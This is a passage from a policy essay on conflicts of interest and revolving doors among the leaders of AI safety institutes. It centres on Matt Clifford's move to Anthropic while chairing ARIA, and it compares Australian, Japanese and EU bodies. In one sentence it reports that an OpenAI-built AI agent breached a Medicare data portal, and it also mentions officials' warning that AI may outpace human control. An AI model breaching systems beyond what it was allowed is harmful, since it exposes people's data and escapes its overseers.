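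There is no public sign that Leung softened a finding for OpenAI or any other company. While she held both jobs, the institute let The New York Times report its red team's success against OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. But AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, so it would be useful to know whether Leung has any in OpenAI. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the September 2026 one mentions this, or whether she stayed out of work on OpenAI's models. She may have had none, or have sold them years ago and told the department, but the government could easily have made that clear.

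At the end of September 2026 Leung left both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She still holds a position at the institute while advising the government, but she no longer runs the institute's technical work. If the government treats a vice-chair as a board member, the code for board members would require her to declare any relevant interest publicly.

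### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, signed a letter to Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister since July. The institute published it online the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnikell is a career official who came through the civil service's graduate scheme and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

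They warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times quoted these passages in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

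Burnham read out the main conclusion to a committee of MPs on Monday, including the words about uncertainty. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This was a good way to handle scientific advice, because readers could compare the officials' letter with how the prime minister used it.

The letter also seems to have affected policy. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, in The Week, cites the Financial Times's view that AI had been "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. Tom Ough, in UnHerd, credited both the letter and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions with changing the prime minister's mind. The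 attack came only about a week before the letter, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letter made. De Zoete's contacts may have helped it reach Burnham quickly, but any director of the institute could probably have got a warning this serious to him.

The letter was also politically useful. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue", and a frightening letter from government experts helps a prime minister explain why he is acting. The directors may have prepared it for the occasion, since they wrote it the day before Burnham was due to face MPs, but that doesn't mean they exaggerated. They stressed how uncertain they were, and at least one company with money to lose was taking similar risks seriously. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six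 weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Burnham asked for the publication of advice that supported his plans. Advice that conflicted with them would be a better test of the institute's independence. Suppose de Zoete and Burnikell write to him next year that a model is unsafe, just after its developer has promised to invest £1 billion in Britain. Burnham might prefer to keep the letter private, and de Zoete would have to decide how hard to argue with him.

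The institute is also becoming more involved in making policy. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the extra £120 million it received in the Budget is for developing standards. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. If the institute helps to write standards and later studies how well they work, its leaders will have a reason to find that they work well.

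Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute than the prime minister has. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff in July 2026, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that the institute confirmed nothing until September and then offered a date when MPs would be away. He told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, and asked for a reply by 15 September. De Zoete was not responsible for the whole delay, because he became director only in August. He also answered another committee's written questions that month, about the institute's access to Mythos 5.1.

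## From government adviser to AI company: Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Matt Clifford, Jade Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends taxpayers' money on high-risk science. Officials had agreed to him holding both roles, but five days after the arrangement became public, he announced that he would leave ARIA.

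### Public jobs and private investments

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm. The government appointed him ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the dates of his other public jobs. From August 2023 he was Rishi Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 3 November, the day after the summit ended, he joined the advisory board of the new AI Safety Institute, where he became vice-chair.

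Labour kept him on after it won the 2024 election. Between 22 July and 3 September he led the review for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for using AI and building up the British AI industry. On 13 January 2025 he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. According to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), Feryal Clark, then a minister, told Parliament that the job was unpaid and that Clifford would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. His term was supposed to last a year, but in June he announced that he was leaving. He would continue to chair ARIA and Entrepreneur First, according to the start-up news site Sifted.

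The register lists 40 companies in which Clifford had invested directly, one of which he had since sold. He held four more through a partnership and had money in six private funds, including Plural Platform, which appears to belong to Ian Hogarth's firm. None of the companies is a leading developer of frontier models, but several do related work. Helsing develops AI for military use, and the San Francisco Compute Company rents out computing power. Clifford could therefore profit from almost any policy that brought AI start-ups more customers or cheaper computing. The register doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell which holdings mattered to him.

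He also declared that a relative was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Leung's former think tank, and had been seconded to DSIT.

### The conditions of the 2025 post

Clifford agreed to 15 conditions when he became adviser. The strictest applied to companies that do much of their business in one of five areas: AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills in Britain, and computing or digital infrastructure. While he was adviser, he could not make new investments in such companies or take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them. He also needed the permanent secretary's written agreement to change the size of any existing holding.

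Suppose he owned £50,000 (an invented figure) of shares in a company that rents out AI chips, and learned that ministers were about to spend heavily on computing power. The freeze would stop him from buying more shares before the announcement. But he would keep the shares he already had, so he would gain if his advice made the company more valuable. If he asked to sell while he was adviser, the permanent secretary could make him forgo any rise in value since the day before he started. If he waited until he had left, the published conditions wouldn't limit his profit.

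The freeze also barred Clifford from changing his stake in any fund where he was a passive investor and held more than about £2,500 in any one company through it. A £100,000 stake spread evenly over 20 companies would have been frozen, because it comes to £5,000 in each. If the same stake were spread evenly over 50 companies, he would have held £2,000 in each and could have added to it or sold it.

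Clifford was required to sell his shares in only one company, Faculty, the British AI firm whose shares Hogarth had also given up. He had six months to try, at a price no higher than the shares' value when he signed the agreement. By 24 February 2025, six weeks after he became adviser, the register listed the holding as "now divested in full". DSIT does not explain why it singled out Faculty. It had told Hogarth that the company was out of scope, so it had either changed its view or considered the adviser's job more sensitive. Unless Clifford bought the shares later, he also owned them while he sat on the institute's board and led the review for the action plan. The register lists no conditions for either role.

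Clifford had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest, and from every public procurement decision, whether or not he owned part of a bidder. While he was adviser and for ten weeks afterwards, he had to stay out of investment decisions at his own firm, Entrepreneur First, and could not give it investment advice. He also could not advise its companies in the five areas, and the firm could not invest in any of those companies that he had coached since becoming adviser. The permanent secretary could release him early by confirming that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about the relevant part of the industry.

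Someone who knows a government's spending plans is likely to remember them ten weeks later. DSIT seems to have recognised this, because it also required Clifford to discuss with the permanent secretary, when he left, whether he still had inside information and how it might affect his investing. The outcome of that discussion, if it took place, is not public.

Hogarth's register is vaguer than Clifford's in most respects. It names only some of his holdings, and his procurement condition covers only companies in which he had a financial interest. But the safeguard was stronger for Hogarth, who had to get rid of the investments most closely related to his work, while Clifford could keep nearly all of his. As with David Sacks, there is a case for letting Clifford keep more, since he advised on policy for a whole industry and did not oversee tests of particular companies' models.

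None of the 15 conditions stopped Clifford from joining an AI developer after he left. He needed permission for new jobs only while he was an adviser.

### His seat at the institute

It is unclear when Clifford left the institute's advisory board. DSIT's register listed the appointment as "Ongoing" in February 2025. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), dated 9 January, still listed him as the board's vice-chair. But it also listed him as the prime minister's adviser, a job he had left the previous summer, so ARIA had probably not updated his entry.

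The government does not appear to have published an end date for Clifford's term as vice-chair. If he still held the role on 2 September 2026, an Anthropic executive was advising the institute that tests Anthropic's models, which would have been a worse conflict than the one at ARIA. Two parliamentary committees wrote to ministers about him that month and neither mentioned the role, so he had probably given it up by then. Leung became vice-chair at the end of the month, and the government could have made this clear by saying whom she replaced.

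### Officials approve two jobs at once

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) had just taken over from DSIT as ARIA's sponsor. As McDonald, BIST's science minister, later explained, officials assessed whether they could reduce the actual and perceived conflicts enough for Clifford to stay at ARIA, and decided that they could. In August they agreed terms with the interim permanent secretary, including Clifford's recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and limits on his use of ARIA's information.

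Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment on 2 September. He would be managing director of international affairs in a policy team of 70, reporting to the company's chief global affairs officer, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The job was full-time, and he would continue to chair Entrepreneur First. His role covered Britain, the rest of Europe, India and the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* on the Greek news site Dnews.

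The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing Sifted, reported that ARIA was already an Anthropic customer and held commercial licences with it and other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives used outside lawyers and handled the discussions behind an "ethical wall", an arrangement that keeps someone away from information and decisions that involve their other interests.

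A wall of this kind can work for a software licence, because executives can negotiate the price of Claude without telling the chair. A wall around research funding is much harder to build. Suppose ARIA's board is discussing a grant to a British laboratory trying to make AI models cheaper to run. The result might save Anthropic money or create a competitor, and nobody, including Clifford, knows which at that stage. He can't withdraw from everything that might affect Anthropic without withdrawing from much of ARIA's work on AI.

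In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group called The New Contract, identified another weakness. ARIA's chair can see confidential information about small British companies, and Anthropic buys small companies. Darling counted at least four acquisitions in 2026, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. Recusal would not help much, because ARIA's staff would have no reason to keep a company's file from Clifford if they didn't know that Anthropic might want to buy that company.

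In the officials' defence, Clifford would not have been the only member of ARIA's board with a job in AI. The agency's register lists Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, and Nick McKeown, an adviser to the language-model developer AI21. An agency that funds new technology needs people who understand it, and officials may have seen Clifford's case as similar. But he was the chair, and Anthropic was hiring him to deal with governments, including the one ARIA is part of.

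### Five days in September

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether the government could imagine a conflict so serious that recusal would not be enough and the person would have to change jobs.

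Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on Monday 7 September. He said he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling on X that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be true, because Onwurah's letter made it embarrassing for him to stay even if nobody asked him to go.

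He did not leave at once. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to remain until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. For those two months he would chair ARIA and work for Anthropic, which was the arrangement MPs had objected to, except that it now had an end date and more rules. McDonald set out the rules in his reply to Onwurah on 18 September:

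- Clifford stays out of discussions and decisions, including funding decisions, that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
- He does not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage, and he keeps sensitive government information confidential. ARIA also takes care not to share sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately.
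- ARIA agrees no partnerships with Anthropic during the period, and Clifford stays out of any papers, discussions or decisions about possible ones.
- He does not use his position as chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He considers whether Anthropic's public positions could seem to conflict with his duties as interim chair, and raises any concerns early.

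ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

The first rule covers the whole AI sector, so it deals with research funding better than a recusal limited to Anthropic's business would. The rule on fundraising was timely, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and did so in November. The ban on partnerships is the easiest to enforce, but the burden fell on ARIA, which had to give up new work with one of the world's leading AI developers for two months so that its chair could work there. The rules on information and on Anthropic's public positions depend almost entirely on Clifford's judgement and honesty.

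If officials thought all this necessary for two months, it is hard to see why they accepted less for an open-ended arrangement. McDonald only summarised the August terms, so they may have been closer to the later ones than they look, which he could have shown by publishing them.

### What the committees asked and what they learned

In his reply, McDonald gave Onwurah the dates and the new rules, but he did not include the officials' assessment or answer her question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve. He said he was confident in the measures, but he had asked his officials to look for ways the new department could better manage conflicts of interest.

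Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee, which scrutinises BIST, had also written to Reynolds on the day Clifford's resignation became public. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job and what criteria officials had used to decide that they could manage the risks. He asked the department to publish its assessments and advice, complained that it had not told his committee about the resignation directly, and requested a reply by 11 September. It isn't clear whether Reynolds sent one. McDonald's letter to Onwurah addresses some of the same points but not the criteria.

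The committee's attention then seems to have moved to other things. On 27 November Byrne wrote to Anthropic about a report by METR, the testing group that grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It refused to give the committee the passages it had removed from the report, because it said they could help other developers move faster. The letter, signed by Pip White, who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, did not mention Clifford.

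### Which rules covered his next job

Byrne ended by asking Reynolds whether the government would review its rules on moving from senior policy jobs to large technology companies. The main ones are the Business Appointment Rules. They cover ministers and Crown servants, including civil servants and special advisers, and are meant to stop people from profiting from knowledge and contacts they gained in government, as Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* explained. Someone who wants a new job after leaving may have to apply for advice, which usually comes with conditions. Departments handle the great majority of civil servants' applications themselves.

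The most senior people applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, Laurie Magnus. Officials at director general level and above, and the most senior special advisers, apply through their departments to the Civil Service Commission, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, welcomed some of the reforms but warned that a new structure would not be enough, as Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair* reported.

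Clifford probably fell outside both the old system and the new one. In January 2025 an MP asked whether he was a direct ministerial appointment and an unpaid special adviser. Clark replied only that the government had "directly appointed" him and that he was unpaid. The government's notice about the change, *ACOBA's closure* (2025), tells ministers, Crown servants and special advisers where to apply but does not mention direct ministerial appointments. Clifford left Downing Street while ACOBA was still operating, and there is no sign that he had to seek its advice, so its closure did not create the gap.

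That leaves Clifford's own 15 conditions and any rules on later employment that ARIA has under the code for board members. The ten-week limit on the conditions had run out almost a year before he joined Anthropic. McDonald's letter describes no restrictions on Clifford after 6 November.

Other people from Downing Street had joined Anthropic under much tighter limits. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, took a job in its external affairs team in 2025. He had been a special adviser, so the rules applied to him. While in office, his only contact with the company was a May 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of three AI developers, which he observed without speaking. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) still barred him, for two years after leaving government, from having "any engagement" with the British government on Anthropic's behalf. He also could not advise the company on government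 contracts or on policies he had been responsible for.

Sunak became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. For two years after he left office, he could not lobby the government or initiate contact with it on the company's behalf. ACOBA also limited him to advice on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics. He told the committee he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. Both men left government in July 2024, so these limits expired about two months before Clifford joined them at the company.

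ACOBA also considered when the company and the government had made agreements. On 14 February 2025 DSIT signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude in public services and on research with the AI Security Institute. Sunak and Booth-Smith had already left office, which made it harder to see their jobs as a reward. Clifford had been the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser for a month. Nothing published shows that he had any part in the memorandum, and he did not join Anthropic until 18 months later. But an independent committee would have asked him about it and published the answer, as ACOBA did for Sunak and Booth-Smith.

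Under these rules, an official who had attended one meeting without speaking could not contact the government for Anthropic for two years, but Clifford, who had led the country's AI strategy, apparently could do so as soon as he left ARIA. The rules depend on the kind of appointment a person held, and they do not seem to cover the kind that gave Clifford his influence on AI policy.

### The objection and the defence

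Tom Brake, a former Liberal Democrat MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, thought the problem went beyond ARIA. He argued that when someone leaves government and soon takes inside knowledge of a policy as sensitive as AI to a private company, that company gains a huge advantage. The move may also weaken the government when it later wants to argue for caution. The Guardian mentioned Clifford's move alongside those of Sunak, who also advises Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former chancellor who works for OpenAI.

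Brake's objection applies more to some of Clifford's knowledge than to the rest. Clifford had been out of Downing Street for over a year, and Andy Burnham had since replaced Keir Starmer and abolished DSIT. Much of what Clifford knew about unannounced policy must have been public or out of date. But what he had learned at ARIA was current, and he still had his government contacts. Darling wrote that British start-ups bidding for government contracts would now compete with a lobbyist who had every important official's phone number. Knowing how British officials reach decisions also stays useful for years, and it is valuable to a company that had signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British firm Nscale in August.

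When news of his appointment came out, Clifford said he thought companies and governments would make the most important decisions about AI together, and that countries wanted real control over how the technology developed. He said his job was to make Anthropic a genuine partner in that. Anthropic maintained that the job would not conflict with his work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). Clifford may well be sincere, and governments do need someone at the company who understands them, but his good intentions don't resolve Brake's concern about what he knew.

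The Next Web reported that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper and that there was no evidence that he had. The public record doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic as a government adviser or at ARIA, or that the company got anything from ARIA because of him.

Darling wants a legal cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company the policy affects. A complete ban would make it harder to recruit people like Clifford, who worked for the prime minister without pay and had a business career to return to. The limits on Booth-Smith could be a milder option. Under them, Clifford could have joined Anthropic when he did but not dealt with the British government for it until the summer of 2027. The company could have coped with that, since it had already hired someone else to handle the British government while Booth-Smith could not. But for the same two years,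 ACOBA also barred Booth-Smith from trying to win business for Anthropic by lobbying contacts he had made in other governments while in office. That limit would have been more awkward for Clifford, who had represented Britain at an international summit and whose new job was to deal with foreign governments.

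## Institutes with other kinds of leaders: Australia, Japan and the European AI Office

Australia put a philosopher who works for its air force in charge of AI safety, Japan chose an insurance company's data chief, and the European Commission chose one of its own officials. None of the three was a founder or an investor. If the conflicts of interest in Britain and America came mainly from the kind of people those governments hired, the Australian, Japanese and European bodies should have fewer conflicts.

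### Australia's philosopher

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in November 2025. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, expected it to be "up and running early in 2026", according to a department transcript. Jobstralia's advertisement for the institute's head, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, is dated 31 December. Kate Conroy started the job about five months later, in May 2026, when the institute had still not formally opened.

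The public learned of her appointment in late May, when two people who were not authorised to speak told ABC News (2026) about it. The department then confirmed that she was "general manager, AI governance" and that her team was setting up the institute, which had A$29.9 million to spend over four years. A few weeks later David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at a Senate hearing why the government had not announced the appointment. Ayres defended the institute's budget and abilities, but Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports no explanation for the lack of an announcement.

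Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy and has spent most of her career in universities and government. She wrote rules for the Queensland government on managing the risks of AI, and co-wrote a framework that became the national standard in 2024. She was also chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems. Such centres in Australia are partnerships between researchers and companies, so that post may have been her closest tie to industry. Public accounts of her career mention no job at a developer of frontier models and no shares in one. Senior Australian officials generally declare their interests privately to the head of their agency, so outsiders cannot check them.

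She has kept a non-commercial outside role. According to ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from an Australian defence think tank, she remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, as a reservist, and holds adjunct posts at two universities. She helped the air force introduce the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, the Poseidon P-8A. If the government asked the institute to review that system, she would be judging her own work. Recusal would deal with this well, because the institute mainly studies commercial models and could do without its head for one review of a military aircraft.

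The more common criticism of Conroy was that she lacked the right connections. When the government announced the institute, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said that its leader needed "credibility in Silicon Valley" to negotiate with companies for access to their models (EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). The reporter who broke the news of Conroy's appointment considered her very qualified. But CW, in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, thought that choosing her over someone from industry or someone with deep technical expertise showed what the government wanted from the job. The job advertisement supports this reading, since it accepted degrees in economics, law and public policy as well as computer science, according to a copy titled *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*.

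Australia can also learn about new models from the UK. On 25 May it signed an agreement under which UK AISI and the Australian institute share information on what frontier models can do and may exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Conroy can therefore learn some of the British findings without knowing anyone at OpenAI. But this depends on the British testers keeping their access to models, which the White House reportedly asked companies to suspend that September.

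By July the institute had begun two research projects. One, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when several AI agents interact without supervision. The other, with the national science agency, CSIRO, is on alignment. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, questioned whether the budget was large enough for the institute's wide remit, and noted that Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year, while Australia's averages about A$7.5 million. Australia's institute does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model yet.

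The Australian institute's powers may soon grow. In June an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear about it until September. On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies and would require them to allow independent evaluations of their models (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The institute would carry out those evaluations. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

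A legal right to examine a model is useful only to people who know how to do it. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The government will probably have to recruit some of them from AI companies, and some of Conroy's staff would then have the conflicts of interest that her appointment avoided.

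### Japan's part-time insurer

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it, as its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, described in Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). The government moved this quickly partly by borrowing staff. Two years later the institute had about 20 full-time staff and another 10 who also worked elsewhere. Hiramoto had moved from NTT Data, an IT company, into government about 20 years earlier.

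Akiko Murakami has been the institute's executive director since it began. She researched language processing at IBM for 16 years and then spent five working on Watson, the company's AI system, according to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*. In 2021 she joined Sompo Japan, a large insurer. A slide presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), dated 1 July, lists her as Sompo Japan's current chief data officer. It also lists her as chief data officer of the whole Sompo group, a post she took in 2025 while already running the institute.

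Ian Hogarth also kept a private job, at his investment firm, but he chaired UK AISI while a full-time official ran it. Murakami is in effect the institute's chief executive while also being a senior executive of the insurance group Sompo. Sompo does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bad test result for one of their models would not obviously help or hurt it. But the institute mostly writes guidance for companies that use AI, such as its March 2026 guide to the duties of a chief AI officer. Sompo is one of those companies, so a Sompo executive might prefer guidance that is cheap to follow.

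She could also meet the same AI developer in both jobs. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive visited Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute the same day. Murakami attended the meeting. Nothing published suggests that Sompo was negotiating to buy Anthropic's software at the time, but if it had been, she would have had a reason unrelated to safety to stay on good terms with the company. The institute deserves credit for disclosing her outside posts, but its presentation does not mention any matters she withdraws from.

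Her company experience has not given the institute the ability to test frontier models. Japan's Cabinet Office judged in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It relied on national laboratories and had recently begun to hire contractors. NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful answers, and the institute released it under its own name. NEC also sells AI systems, so outsourcing may have introduced a contractor's conflict of interest that Murakami's declarations would not cover.

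The institute's publications include guides to evaluation and red teaming, a free evaluation tool, and reports on joint tests with other countries' institutes. Its memorandum with Anthropic, however, covers shared information, tools and discussions of future technology, and does not provide for early access to models. The Cabinet Office says that testing new products from companies with such agreements is future work.

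The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money. The Japan AI Safety Institute agreed, and added that limits on civil servants' pay made recruitment difficult. The institute also complained in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that its many layers of governance made it hard to act quickly. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in its work. The government's extra budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, more than 20 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. In December 2025 Takaichi also called for a staff of 200, like Britain's.

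The plan is for the institute to have 60 people within a year and 100 within three. It is hiring researchers, and ministries have been asked to lend it 13 officials for a year or two each. A ruling-party committee wants it to be able to pay more than the civil service does, roughly as UK AISI did with its technical allowance.

### Career officials in Brussels

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in economics. The office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff, who can generally work for the Commission for at most six years. Like British researchers on 24-month contracts, they have to think about their next job.

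The Japanese institute puts the European AI Office's staff at about 60. The Commission said in 2024 that it planned to have more than 140, so the Japanese figure may include only the people who work on safety. Neither figure shows how many of the staff can test a model.

Before hiring someone, the Commission must check for any personal interest that could impair the candidate's independence, under the EU's Staff Regulations, the employment law for its officials. The candidate must declare actual and potential conflicts on a form. Once in the job, officials must report any matter in which they have such an interest, and the Commission can take the matter away from them. They may not keep or buy a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake is large enough to affect their independence. This rule goes further than the British code for board members, which does not require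 anyone to sell shares, but the Commission has to decide how large a stake is too large.

The rules on later jobs apply for two years after someone leaves. Suppose an engineer who has tested a developer's models for the AI Office resigns in January 2027 and wants to join that developer. Until January 2029 she must tell the Commission about any new job before she takes it. If the job is related to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or set conditions, such as a ban on working on the models she tested. If the Commission does not answer within 30 working days, she may take the job.

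The Commission must also, in principle, bar former senior officials for 12 months from lobbying their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. It has to publish a list of these cases every year. The rest of the system is mostly private, so the public would probably never learn what the engineer had declared or which conditions she had accepted.

These rules apply to contract staff as well as permanent officials, with some adjustments. If Elizabeth Kelly and Matt Clifford had been Commission staff, the Commission could have refused or restricted their moves to Anthropic, which American and British rules did not prevent. It might not have done so, since the rules leave it a lot of discretion.

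The AI Office also depends less on the goodwill of AI companies. Under the AI Act it can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. However, the act mainly concerns models on the European market, and it gives the office no general right to test a model months before release. UK AISI has often been able to do this because companies agreed. The office's best-known publications are rules and guidance for developers, including a code of practice, rather than test results.

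### Fewer shares, but other loyalties

Career officials can lead an institute with excellent access to models. Oliver Ilott and Adam Beaumont, both government officials, ran UK AISI while it was testing models before release. But they relied on researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and until at least December 2025 they worked alongside a chair who was an investor. Appointing an official as leader can reduce concern about the leader's own finances but leave similar conflicts among staff whose interests the public never sees.

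Academics may have company ties too. AI developers pay for some university research, and a professor who hopes for another grant has a reason not to criticise the company that funds it. Public programmes can also involve private money. In 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced a fund of about ¥3 billion for alignment research, which Japan's Cabinet Office describes as a partnership between governments and the private sector. There is no sign that Conroy has received money from an AI developer, but another professor might have.

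Officials who own no shares in AI companies still work for governments that want something from those companies. The Japanese institute's proposed purpose is to make Japan the easiest country to develop and use AI in. Australia's government is trying to persuade developers to train their models in Australia, and its institute is part of the industry department. An official in either country could feel pressure to tone down a report about a company that was about to invest, as Jade Leung could have when she advised the British prime minister.

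Comparing the three bodies can't show how much the choice of leader matters, because they differ in too many other ways. UK AISI's annual budget is about 16 times the Australian average. The Commission can fine developers, but the Japanese institute can't. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can ask them for favours that the Australian government can't. A famous investor in charge of the Australian institute might have got no more access than Conroy has.

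Australia could provide better evidence in a few years. If its new law passes and Conroy stays, the institute will gain a legal right to examine models under the same leader. If it then starts publishing serious tests, its lack of Silicon Valley connections will have mattered less than its lack of legal power. If it still has nobody who can test models well, Noetel's worry about attracting talent will look justified.

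## What research on other agencies shows about revolving doors

Older agencies offer better evidence than a comparison of AI institutes, because hundreds or thousands of their officials make similar decisions and many later work for firms on the other side of those decisions. Economists studying these agencies have found both officials who went easy on future employers and officials who were tougher than their colleagues, sometimes in the same study.

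### Favours, skill and access

Former congressman Barney Frank thought that for credit rating analysts, criticising a company and then hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019). Economists call going easy on a possible employer rent seeking. If it is common, officials who later join a firm should have treated that firm more gently than their colleagues did, especially just before they left.

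Economists call the opposite prediction the human capital hypothesis. A law firm may want a recruit who knows the rules and can find the weak point in a case, and an official can demonstrate both by being tough. If the hypothesis is right, officials who leave should have been stricter or more accurate than those who stayed, especially when they join employers that make heavy use of that skill. Both predictions can hold for the same official, who may be strict with everyone except her next employer.

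A separate claim is that firms pay former officials more for their contacts than for their knowledge. If so, a former official's income should fall when an important contact loses power, because she has lost access even though she knows as much as before. If firms were paying for her expertise, her income should hardly change.

### Lawyers who won more before they left

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many trial lawyers to private firms that may defend clients against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) examined whether this weakened the SEC's cases. It traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 31 per cent of the lawyers had joined private law firms. The study appeared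 in a journal in 2015 as *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*.

Nobody can directly observe how hard a lawyer tried, so the researchers judged toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether the defendant also faced criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They ignored whether the SEC won or settled, because 93 per cent of the cases settled and both strong and weak cases can settle.

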